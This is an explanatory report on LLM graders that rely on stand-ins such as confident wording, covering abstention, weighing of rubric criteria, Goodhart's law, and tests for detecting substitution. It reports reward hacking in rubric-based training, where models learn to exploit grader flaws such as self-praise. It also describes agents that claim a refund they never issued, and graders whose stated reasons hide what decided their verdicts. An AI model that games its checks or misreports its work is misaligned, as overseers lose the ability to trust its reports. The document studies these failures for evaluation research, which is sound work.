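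Even when a grader does abstain, the final score may not show it. The Autorubric framework can skip the criterion, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to politeness, a clear explanation and the refund, and the grader passes the first two and abstains on the third. Counting the abstention as zero gives 2/3, or 67%. Skipping the criterion lowers the maximum score, so the agent gets 2/2, or 100%, even though the grader could not tell whether the customer received the refund. Rao and Callison-Burch skipped such criteria in their own tests of Autorubric unless they stated otherwise.

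### What graders abstain on

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three low-cost LLM graders with these default prompts. Each grader made 5,003 judgments on material from seven public benchmarks. The table shows how often each abstained.

| Material | Judgments per grader | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers and health replies | 1,225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
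| Whole dialogues | 250 | 11 | 21 | 14 |
| Assistant replies | 360 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Long answers to everyday questions | 360 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Essays, dialogue turns and dialogue replies | 2,808 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Together they abstained 65 times in about 15,000 judgments, or 0.4%. Of those abstentions, 45 concerned a single criterion, whether a dialogue system "is able to recover from errors that it makes", which the graders applied to only 25 dialogues. Human raters could also answer "not applicable" and did so in 29 of 125 ratings, usually noting that the system had made no error. The graders probably abstained on this criterion for much the same reason, which had little to do with missing facts.

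Most criteria in the first row concern whether an answer contains a particular point or behaviour, which graders can check by reading the answer, so the zeros there don't show reluctance to abstain. The factual criteria are a better test, because the graders had to judge whether 90 assistant replies were correct and whether 120 long answers were factual, all without reference answers. Luna abstained on at most one of these 210 judgments, Gemini on at most six and DeepSeek on at most seven. The graders may have known many of the facts, but it seems unlikely that they could check nearly all of them from memory.

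Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. Jev abstained on eight of the 90 correctness judgments. Seven of the eight replies it was grading contained little to check, such as a "You're welcome!" message or a list of invented superpowers. Only one, an outline that named breweries in an Arkansas town, made claims that someone would need to look up.

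These counts don't isolate the effect of "use rarely", because the yes-or-no criteria and the criteria with levels differed in the wording of the option, the scale and the material. Nobody ran the same criteria with and without "use rarely". Kanke's two graders never answered "unknown" about the novelty of 415 experiments either.

### A learned tendency to answer

The way developers score models may teach the models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Moon attributes this argument to Kalai and colleagues, who propose giving t points for an abstention, so that guessing has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. A model trained under the usual scoring could also guess when it grades.

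*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included over 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the datasets from mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question, which puts a model in much the same position as a grader without the deciding fact.

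Two models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing information. Larger Llama models abstained about as often as smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared successive versions of another model, Tülu 3, and found that abstention fell after the training stage that rewards answers a program can check, which fits the argument about scoring. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention without much loss of precision.

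These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they were answering questions, not grading. Newer evidence is mixed. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

Larger graders can be more likely to abstain when fact-checking. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compared ten graders on fixed sets of evidence. On claims with a definite reference verdict, models with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained more often than one with 9 billion. Nobody had checked whether the evidence supplied was sufficient, so some of those abstentions may have been correct. Rules in the software around a grader can also change its verdict to "not enough information". Across the ten graders, these rules removed a correct verdict more than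 twice as often as they produced one, so a system's abstention rate can be a poor measure of how often the grader itself abstains.

A verdict given without evidence can still be correct. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which large models tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when the supplied text was insufficient, but also often answered correctly from memory. The paper therefore doesn't automatically count a verdict as an error when the grader had no evidence.

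### Noticing a problem and ruling anyway

The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. Graders may therefore give some unsupported verdicts even when their reasoning has identified a problem.

Xu tested whether graders could recognize conflicting evidence when asked about it directly. In a fresh conversation, each grader saw a claim and its evidence again and had to say whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with an exact quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When they had correctly picked a side, they reported a conflict in only 8% and 12% of cases, respectively. The other two models often missed conflicts they had reported earlier, so Xu drew no conclusion about them.

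The new question pointed the two graders to the conflict, so their answers show that they could recognise it, but not that they had recognised it when they gave their verdicts.

It is less clear whether graders notice missing evidence. On 35 claims that annotators had marked as lacking enough evidence, the four newer graders still picked a side in 9% to 29% of cases. They seldom reported a conflict on these claims in the fresh conversation, and Xu concludes that they could tell missing evidence from conflicting evidence but picked a side anyway. But the question was only about conflict, and a grader would also answer "no" if it thought all the evidence pointed one way, so the answers don't show whether graders noticed that evidence was missing. Models can also fail to notice when a criterion itself calls for ungrounded verification.

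### When the rubric has no rule for weighing its criteria

Sometimes a grader has every fact it needs, but the rubric still doesn't determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a benchmark, TradeoffBench. In its example, someone asks how to get to campus. Response A offers a walk or a bus ride and mentions the cost, while response B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, and the last two columns show two sets of weights the rubric allows.

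| Criterion | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With the first weights, A scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B scores 0.30. The second weights reverse the scores. More generally, let w_k be the weight of criterion k. Let x_k be +1 if A does better on that criterion, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The rubric supports A only if Σ w_k x_k is positive for every permitted set of weights, and supports B only if it is always negative. Here the sum is +0.40 with the first weights and −0.40 with the second, so the rubric supports neither.

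A grader that names a winner instead of saying it cannot tell has added a view about which criteria matter more. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the grader doesn't state that view. The term describes the verdict, not the model's intent.

A controlled test removed the difficulty of reading the responses by showing six open-weight models only which response did better on each of five criteria. None of the models reasoned before answering. The prompt stated that a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. It told the models not to infer weights for the criteria or decide by majority vote, and to answer "underdetermined" whenever each response was better on at least one criterion.

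All six models were right on all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 equal pairs. But on the 1,345 conflicts, GLM-4-9B picked a winner 81% of the time, and the other five models did so 9% to 26% of the time. The models had the right option and explicit instructions to use it, so neither a missing option nor discouragement can explain their picks.

Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two responses. In 577 cases, a model picked the same response in both orders, and it was always the one that won more criteria, as under the banned majority rule. These stable picks were only about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported picks in the original order. Many of the others depended on which response came first, so majority voting doesn't explain all the unsupported picks.

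Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. They also got all 3,402 control cases right, so they weren't answering "underdetermined" every time.

A stronger model, GPT-6.1-sol, judged the responses themselves in 200 conflicts, each shown in both orders (400 presentations). With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. When the prompt left the trade-offs unspecified, it picked one in 176 presentations (44%), although its own scores showed a conflict in all 400. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all presentations), it didn't state the premise that decided its choice. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

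A grader given an explicit rule can still disagree with people about whether there is a conflict. On 23 pairs of ordinary chatbot responses where four human raters had all found the same conflict, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. In each of the 16, it had scored one response ahead without any trade-off, so it applied the rule correctly, but to scores that differed from the raters'.

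Pan and colleagues found that the source of the scores matters even when no model is involved. The strict rule contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when applied to that person's own scores, and in 28.8% when applied to the average scores of three other raters.

Stating a premise makes the choice visible, but the choice can still be wrong. On another set of human comparisons, the strict rule decided 78.0% of 30,425 pairs. Pan and colleagues then required each of the four criteria to have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40, which decided another 756 pairs. Where people had a clear preference, these extra decisions contradicted it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the strict rule.

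Silent value completion is closely related to proxy substitution. In both, the grader gives a verdict that its criteria and evidence don't support, and its reasons omit what filled the gap. In silent value completion the grader lacks a rule, whereas in proxy substitution it lacks a fact or hasn't checked one. A billing record can show whether the shop issued a refund, but the grader can't look up the correct weights for the campus question, because whoever wrote the rubric has to choose them. So even if the grader judged all four criteria correctly, its verdict that A is better has no correct answer to match.

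### Do the written reasons reveal what drove the verdict?

In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiments, invented dates changed graders' choices, but most of the graders' explanations didn't mention them. Similarly, GPT-6.1-sol stated its premise in only 57 of the 176 conflicts in which it picked a winner. In 52 of the other 119, it gave only scores and a verdict, with no explanation that could have disclosed or concealed the premise.

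It stated its premises more often when it judged ordinary chatbot responses with unspecified trade-offs. Of the 36 winners it picked despite a conflict in its own scores, it stated a premise for 29 and gave none for six, and one case was unclear. Disclosure therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the requested format. A stated premise may also be a justification that the model added afterwards. Pan and colleagues checked whether a premise appeared but didn't test whether changing it would change the verdict.

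A grader can pick a side even after listing evidence for the other. In another of Xu's tests, graders listed the evidence for and against a claim before they ruled. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly picked a side on a conflicting claim, it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33 cases, and the two open-weight models in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37. A reader could have caught many of these errors by comparing the list with the verdict, but the list wouldn't explain why the grader preferred one side.

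*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* found 27 replies with a similar contradiction, such as a verdict of "supported" when the grader had marked every passage as refuting the claim. In 19 of them, the grader's assessments of the passages pointed to the correct verdict.

None of these experiments withheld the fact that decides the verdict and then checked whether the grader's explanation mentioned the proxy it used instead. In Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch require a reason with every verdict so that people can audit it, but they warn that these explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations and can't replace human review.

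Asking for the reasons before the verdict doesn't make the grader's doubts easier to measure. Xu examined the probabilities that one model assigned to its possible verdicts after writing its reasoning. In all 279 replies, the verdict it gave had a probability of at least 0.99998. In the 57 cases where it wrongly picked a side, "conflicting" wasn't among the 20 likeliest next words or word fragments. The model had already settled on a side in its written reasoning, so the probabilities didn't reflect any earlier doubt.

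## Does it matter if the stand-in usually agrees with the criterion?

A team may knowingly keep a grader that follows a stand-in. In the invented set of 1,000 transcripts, passing every confident closing gave the right verdict 87% of the time. Reading closings is also easier than looking up the true outcome of every transcript, which takes access and effort. Whether 87% is good enough depends on how the team uses the verdicts and on whether the agent keeps behaving as it did when the 87% was measured.

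### When a rough stand-in is good enough

A stand-in can work well for deciding what to check first. Suppose the shop's staff have time to look up the outcomes of 150 transcripts. A random selection would uncover about 30 of the 200 failures. Checking the 150 transcripts without a confident closing would uncover 110, more than three times as many. The other 90 failures are among the transcripts with confident closings, so the shop shouldn't treat those as verified.

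A stand-in can also rank systems well enough if its error rates are similar for all of them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) makes this case for search. It tested UMBRELA, an LLM grader that judges how relevant a passage is to a query, on systems submitted to TREC, an annual evaluation of search technology. It concluded that UMBRELA's judgments can replace human ones for measuring how well whole systems perform.

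The ranking of systems from UMBRELA and the ranking from people had a Kendall's τ of 0.89. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the rankings disagree about roughly one pair in 18.

Clarke and Dietz's reply, *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024), showed that agreement was much weaker among the best systems. For the top 20, τ was 0.51, so the two rankings ordered 24% of system pairs differently. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because people had judged only 27 queries. Still, the results support using UMBRELA to tell good systems from poor ones, not to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

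### When every closing becomes confident

Now suppose the agent starts to end every transcript confidently and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 800 | 800 |
| Transcripts the grader passes | 850 | 1,000 |
| Failures the grader passes | 90 | 200 |
| Verdicts that match the outcome | 87% | 80% |
| Success rate among passes | 89% | 80% |

The reported pass rate rises from 85% to 100%, although the agent succeeds no more often than before. Every run now passes, so the verdict carries no information, and the chance of success is 80% with or without it. The agreement figure hides most of this because it falls by only seven points, to 80%, which still sounds respectable.

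The change can also alter which decision is right. If a wrong pass does five times as much harm as a wrong fail, the shop was right to accept the confident group before, when it contained 8.4 successes for every failure. Now it contains only four for every failure, so the shop would do better to reject everything or check the billing system.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A developer might try several prompts for the agent and keep the one with the highest pass rate. If the prompts are otherwise equally good, that prompt will be the one that makes the agent sound most confident.

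This is a case of Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and those measures had stopped tracking inflation. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Strathern gave the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

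Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be real but depend on the conditions in which people collected the data. In the example, a confident closing did mean an 89% chance of success, but only while the agent often sounded less sure after a failure. A validation study from that period, including any statistical test of the stand-in, would no longer apply once that changed.

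*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The refund example fits the causal one. The agent used to sound confident because it had succeeded, but sounding confident doesn't help it succeed. The extremal mechanism appears only under strong optimisation, so a measure can seem reliable while people optimise it gently, then fail with little warning.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimising the measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are relatively common. The refund example is weak, since the agent's success rate stays at 80%.

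### Training a model on a grader's scores

Developers put much more pressure on a stand-in when they train a model on a grader's scores. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each prompt, an LLM grader scores them against a rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a grader's errors only add noise when the responses are fixed, but training turns any systematic error into an incentive.

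In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, so training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader was improving the model. Around step 240, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

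Sonnet can be wrong too, but if it were always too strict by the same amount, its curve would have the same shape as GPT-4o-mini's, only lower. Constant strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria, close to the invented grader's 87%. Every 25 steps during training, they looked at the criteria for which the model being trained had just started to earn credit. They then calculated what share of these criteria, weighted by importance, all three panel models rejected.

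| Training grader | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The 83% was therefore a poor guide to the credits that mattered for training. It described the grader's accuracy on the untrained model's responses, but the model was learning to produce the kinds of response the grader got wrong. A better grader greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it.

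In most of these errors, the grader had the evidence it needed, since the rubrics were mainly about whether a response contained particular content. But in 21% of the wrong credits, the grader still used a stand-in, accepting a response for being on the right topic instead of checking that it made the required claim.

A rubric can itself be a stand-in for quality. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

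Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting is a reason. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and under 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. A model could therefore gain more by adding content than by avoiding mistakes. The researchers didn't test this by changing the weights, they ran each set-up only once, and they used no human judges for these comparisons. But LLM graders often favour longer answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter originals is more notable.

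### Why a useful stand-in may fail sooner

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a known fault into the grader so that they could watch a model discover it. The training score was

J_biased = J_unbiased + 0.5 · b,

where J_unbiased is an ordinary grader's score and b is 1 if the response has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The features included certain words, a fixed format and praise for the response itself. In six of eight runs, the model learned to use the feature, and the training score pulled away from the ordinary score.

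Wang and colleagues also measured whether each feature accompanied good work early in training, before any exploitation. They used an odds ratio, which divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. On an instruction-following task, the model began to exploit the favoured words, which had a ratio of 1.09, at about step 116, and self-praise, which had a ratio of 0.53, at about step 478. They suggest that when a feature and good work occur together, training reinforces both.

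If that result holds more widely, it weakens the case for using stand-ins that usually agree with the criterion, because the correlation that makes a stand-in useful also helps a model find it. But six runs with an artificial bonus are weak evidence.

The harm varied by feature. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the original model scored 42.8, and ordinary rubric training raised this to 47.4. Training with the bonus for certain words raised it only to 44.4, and training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Only the self-praise run matches the strong form of Goodhart's law, since it left the model worse than before training.

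Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal which graders are easy to exploit. Yu and colleagues compared versions of a grader that were all 94.6% to 95.3% accurate on regular responses. These versions wrongly gave credit to between 18.0% and 22.4% of responses written to exploit the grader's weaknesses. The version with the highest regular accuracy was among the easier ones to exploit, at 21.2%.

Rubric training can still produce real gains. Yu and colleagues' method, which uses a program to check every criterion that has a definite answer, raised a model's average across 15 image-and-text benchmarks from 73.5 to 78.2. Many of those benchmarks score answers against known results, so the gain doesn't depend only on scores from another rubric grader.

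### Systems with a grader inside them

A grader can influence a system without any training if developers build it in as a component. A search system, for instance, can rank its results by an LLM grader's scores. If an evaluator uses a similar grader, the system has in effect already selected results that will score well in the evaluation.

Clarke and Dietz simulated this by using UMBRELA's scores to reorder the results of every TREC system. The reordering consistently improved the systems according to human judgments. But when UMBRELA graded the reordered results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while human judgments put them between 0.68 and 0.72. Across the top 60 systems, τ between UMBRELA's ranking and the human one fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five, it was −0.40, meaning the rankings put seven of the ten pairs in opposite order.

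This was close to a worst case, because the same scores were used both to reorder and to evaluate. The reordering also seems to have brought the best systems close together in quality, which would make them harder for any grader to rank. The inflated scores are clearer evidence of circularity than the correlation among five systems.

Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that this could happen across the whole field. Researchers first show that a grader agrees with people on existing systems. Developers then build similar graders into new systems, which increasingly produce output that graders score highly. The original agreement was measured on systems without such components, so it no longer shows that the grader can rank the new ones. Inferior systems may then rank highest.

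Dietz concedes that graders often improve the systems that contain them, and describes the gains as "genuine improvements measured with human assessments". Dietz argues that a system's score can become a worse measure of its improvement even as the system gets better. The argument is partly a forecast, because the simulation shows what would happen if every system adopted the grader, but not how many have.

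Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Insider Knowledge* that a system can get near-perfect scores when its developers know or can predict parts of the evaluation. They note that this can happen by accident if developers use a model or prompts similar to the evaluation's.

### Incentives in automated peer review

Researchers also have reason to tailor their papers to LLM reviewers when those reviewers influence which papers a conference accepts. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a model rewrite 60 conference papers without adding any science or changing the findings. LLM reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Clearer writing may merit some of that increase.

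Baumann and colleagues also compared human and AI-generated reviews of 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Average human scores predicted acceptance with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for average AI scores. But acceptance is an imperfect test of quality, and it favours the human scores here. Only about a fifth of the conference's reviews were AI-generated, so human reviews probably had more influence on most decisions.

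They conclude that current AI systems should not write reviews, and that any future system must resist such gaming. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) agrees that gaming is a serious concern but argues that no reviewer relying on proxies can be immune to it. If a machine can detect a feature that helps decide which papers get attention, authors can optimise for it. They may then put less effort into valuable work that the reviewer doesn't measure, such as developing better theory.

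Hullman therefore separates two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering checks that a paper is what it claims to be, using basic signs such as real citations, no plagiarism and results that others can reproduce from the authors' data and code. A sound paper needs these, but they don't make it good. Epistemic filtering uses other signals to judge scientific value, such as whether the authors registered their analysis in advance or whether a result holds up in new data. These signals can mislead in both directions. A model may outperform other models in every replication because its training data included the test questions, while a real effect may fail to replicate in a study too small to detect it.

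Hullman asks developers of review tools to state what each signal is supposed to indicate, which decision it should inform and what could go wrong. She doesn't propose a ban. A statement of this kind for the refund grader might read as follows.

| What to state | Refund grader |
|---|---|
| Fact of interest | Whether the shop issued the refund |
| Signal | A confident closing message |
| Intended decision | Which transcripts staff check first |
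| Assumption linking signal to fact | The agent sounds confident more often after a success |
| Known failure | The agent claims a refund without calling the refund tool |
| Likely misreading | Staff think that "pass" means someone checked the billing record |
| Likely adaptation | Developers choose prompts that make every closing confident |

A statement like this makes the stand-in a declared proxy. The shop then knows which assumption to recheck when the agent changes, though the statement doesn't stop anyone from adapting to the signal. Hullman thinks leaving the final decision to people is not enough, because reviewers often rely too heavily on what a tool shows them.

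She also proposes a stricter standard, in which developers use an explicit model to calculate how much a signal would improve a decision. Her worked example uses a model fitted to psychology studies and two signals: whether a result was statistically significant, and whether an exact replication succeeded. Both signals helped with decisions that depended on how strong a study's effect was relative to its noise, but neither helped when the decision depended on whether the reported effect was in the right direction.

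## How can a substitution be detected?

Developers usually validate an LLM grader by comparing its verdicts with human ones, but this comparison can miss substitution entirely. In the invented set of 1,000 transcripts, a grader that reads only the closing message is right 87% of the time, because confident closings and completed tasks usually occur together. Finding out which of the two a grader follows requires transcripts in which only one is present.

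### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

The people whose verdicts serve as the standard may also use the proxy. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only surface features of paired answers, such as length. These predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. This doesn't prove that people judged by appearance, since they may have preferred longer answers because they were better. But a grader that judged only by appearance could still agree with the MT-Bench voters about two-thirds of the time.

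Controlling for one surface feature doesn't necessarily solve the problem. RewardBench, another of the label sets, tried to remove the advantage of length by making sure the correct answer was never the longer one. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs.

High agreement with people can also hide the errors that matter most. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested LLM graders on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. The graders agreed with a majority of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, while a panel of five people did so on 93.4%. But 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, and a panel of LLM graders flagged only 1.7% of all pairs, so it must have missed most of the faulty ones.

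The result also depends on which people the developer asks. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one grader's scores for 1,600 summaries with scores from two groups. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Each group's combined scores were reliable, so random error among the crowdworkers doesn't explain the gap. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that people sometimes answer survey-style questions on which they have no settled view. Matching those answers would be little evidence of a grader's quality.

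Agreement among graders is no better as a test. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLM graders marked essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), fell from 0.77 to 0.47 without the official answer, but was still higher than the 0.36 among human examiners who had all the materials. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three LLM graders agreed with each other more than three human annotators did, but their rankings had a correlation of at most 0.33 with the human ranking.

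### Four tests that separate the stand-in from the criterion

An experimenter can learn more by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the verdict changes. The table applies to graders that can normally get the evidence they need.

| What changes | What stays the same | Sound grader | Substituting grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outside fact | The artifact and the criterion | Changes its verdict | Keeps its verdict |
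| The stand-in | The outside fact and the criterion | Keeps its verdict | Changes its verdict |
| The criterion, so that the right answer changes | The artifact and the outside fact | Changes its verdict | May keep its verdict |
| The decisive evidence, which the experimenter removes | The artifact and the criterion | Abstains | Keeps its verdict |

The experimenter needs a test copy of the billing system to change the outside fact in the refund case. They save a finished transcript, run the grader, cancel the refund in the test copy without changing the transcript, and run the grader again. To change the stand-in, they rewrite the closing message and leave the billing record as it is.

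A grader without tools must fail the test that changes the fact, because its input is the same before and after the cancellation. The experimenter could have worked out that the grader lacks access without running the test, but its answers also show how it responds to that lack. A grader that answers "cannot assess" both times has not substituted anything, while one that answers "pass" both times and gives the reason "the refund was issued" has reported something it could not have checked.

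Each version also needs several runs, because a verdict may change by chance and an experimenter could easily mistake that change for an effect of the edit. Roy and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 five times on the same pairs of responses. Depending on the rubric, at least one of the five verdicts differed from the majority on 14% to 38% of pairs.

### A worked set of matched pairs

The smallest useful set for the refund grader has four runs, which combine two states of the billing record with two closing messages.

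| Run | Refund in the billing record | Closing message | Grader that checks the record | Grader that follows the message | Grader that checks only after an admission of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Claims a refund | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | No | Claims a refund | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | Yes | Admits failure | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | No | Admits failure | Fail | Fail | Fail |

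Let v₁ to v₄ be a grader's verdicts on the four runs, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average effect of the fact is

F = ½[(v₁ − v₂) + (v₃ − v₄)],

and the average effect of the message is

M = ½[(v₁ − v₃) + (v₂ − v₄)].

The grader that checks the record has F = 1 and M = 0, and the grader that follows the message has F = 0 and M = 1. The grader that checks only after an admission of failure has 0.5 for both.

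If the 1,000 invented transcripts divide the same way, 760 resemble run 1, 90 resemble run 2, 40 resemble run 3 and 110 resemble run 4. The grader that follows the message grades 870 correctly, and the one that checks only after an admission grades 910 correctly, but both pass all 90 false successes. This error is obvious in the four matched runs because rare combinations count as much as common ones there.

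### Changing the fact or the wording

When the deciding fact is in the text, an experimenter can change it by editing the text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote two replies to the same medical conversation, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The researchers checked the replies, but some may still not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. The grader is also a small, old model.

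Chen and colleagues asked seven graders whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and edited the claims in ways that should change the verdict and ways that shouldn't. Some edits changed only style, such as the order of clauses. Others made a claim broader (replacing "in this basin" with "in all basins") or stronger (replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves"). Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict.

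Chen and colleagues converted the graders' scores into verdicts, choosing cut-offs that let them compare all seven graders at similar levels of stability. The verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. All seven graders detected edits that broadened a claim more often than edits that strengthened one, with an average gap of 12.1 percentage points. A test of harmless edits alone would have made these graders look excellent, but a grader that always answers "pass" would also get a perfect score on that test.

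*Judging a Review by its Cover* tests wording on a larger scale. It uses 4,044 rewrites of 674 human peer reviews. Each rewrite keeps the original's judgments and arguments but expresses them differently. GPT-5-mini scored the originals and rewrites on 29 measures of substance, such as analytical depth.

The paper applies two statistical tests to each measure. The first checks whether rewriting shifts the scores at all, and the second checks whether the average shift is negligible, meaning less than 0.2 standard deviations of the score differences. Scores shifted detectably on 23 measures, and the second test showed the shift to be negligible on only seven. One measure is in both groups because its shift was detectable but negligible.

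After rewriting, one measure of overall quality rose by 5.6 points out of 100, while a measure of analytical depth from a different scoring scheme fell by 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Measures tied to concrete content, such as the number of insights, changed the least. For some other measures, a changed score isn't necessarily a mistake. Tone may properly count towards whether a review is constructive, for instance.

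Changing the wording finds only the stand-ins that the experimenter thinks to change. Advani's confident rewrites of honest closing messages flipped 24% of verdicts, but the graders that kept their verdicts may have relied on something else in the transcript. Changing the fact doesn't require the experimenter to guess the stand-in. But it shows only that a grader follows the record, which can be wrong, as it was in Shah and colleagues' test of outdated citations.

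### Changing the criterion

In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar measures what he calls criterion fidelity. A grader with high fidelity changes its verdict when the criterion's meaning changes, but not when only its wording changes. In the harder of his two tasks, the grader compares two short, accurate biographies. They share one fact and differ in another, such as the person's field of work, and the rubric states which fact is worth more. Each pair comes with four versions of the rubric: the original, two paraphrases, and a reversal that makes the other biography win.

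| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original rubric | 78.3% | 72.7% |
| Right on all four versions | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| Right on the reversed rubric, if right on the original | 74.0% | 42.9% |
| Right on both paraphrases, if right on the original | 89.6% | 77.5% |

Some of the drop from the first row to the second is inevitable because the second row requires four correct answers instead of one. If a grader were right 78.3% of the time on each version independently, it would get all four right only about 38% of the time. The third row is more informative. After the rubric was reversed, Llama picked the right biography less often than it would have by guessing at random.

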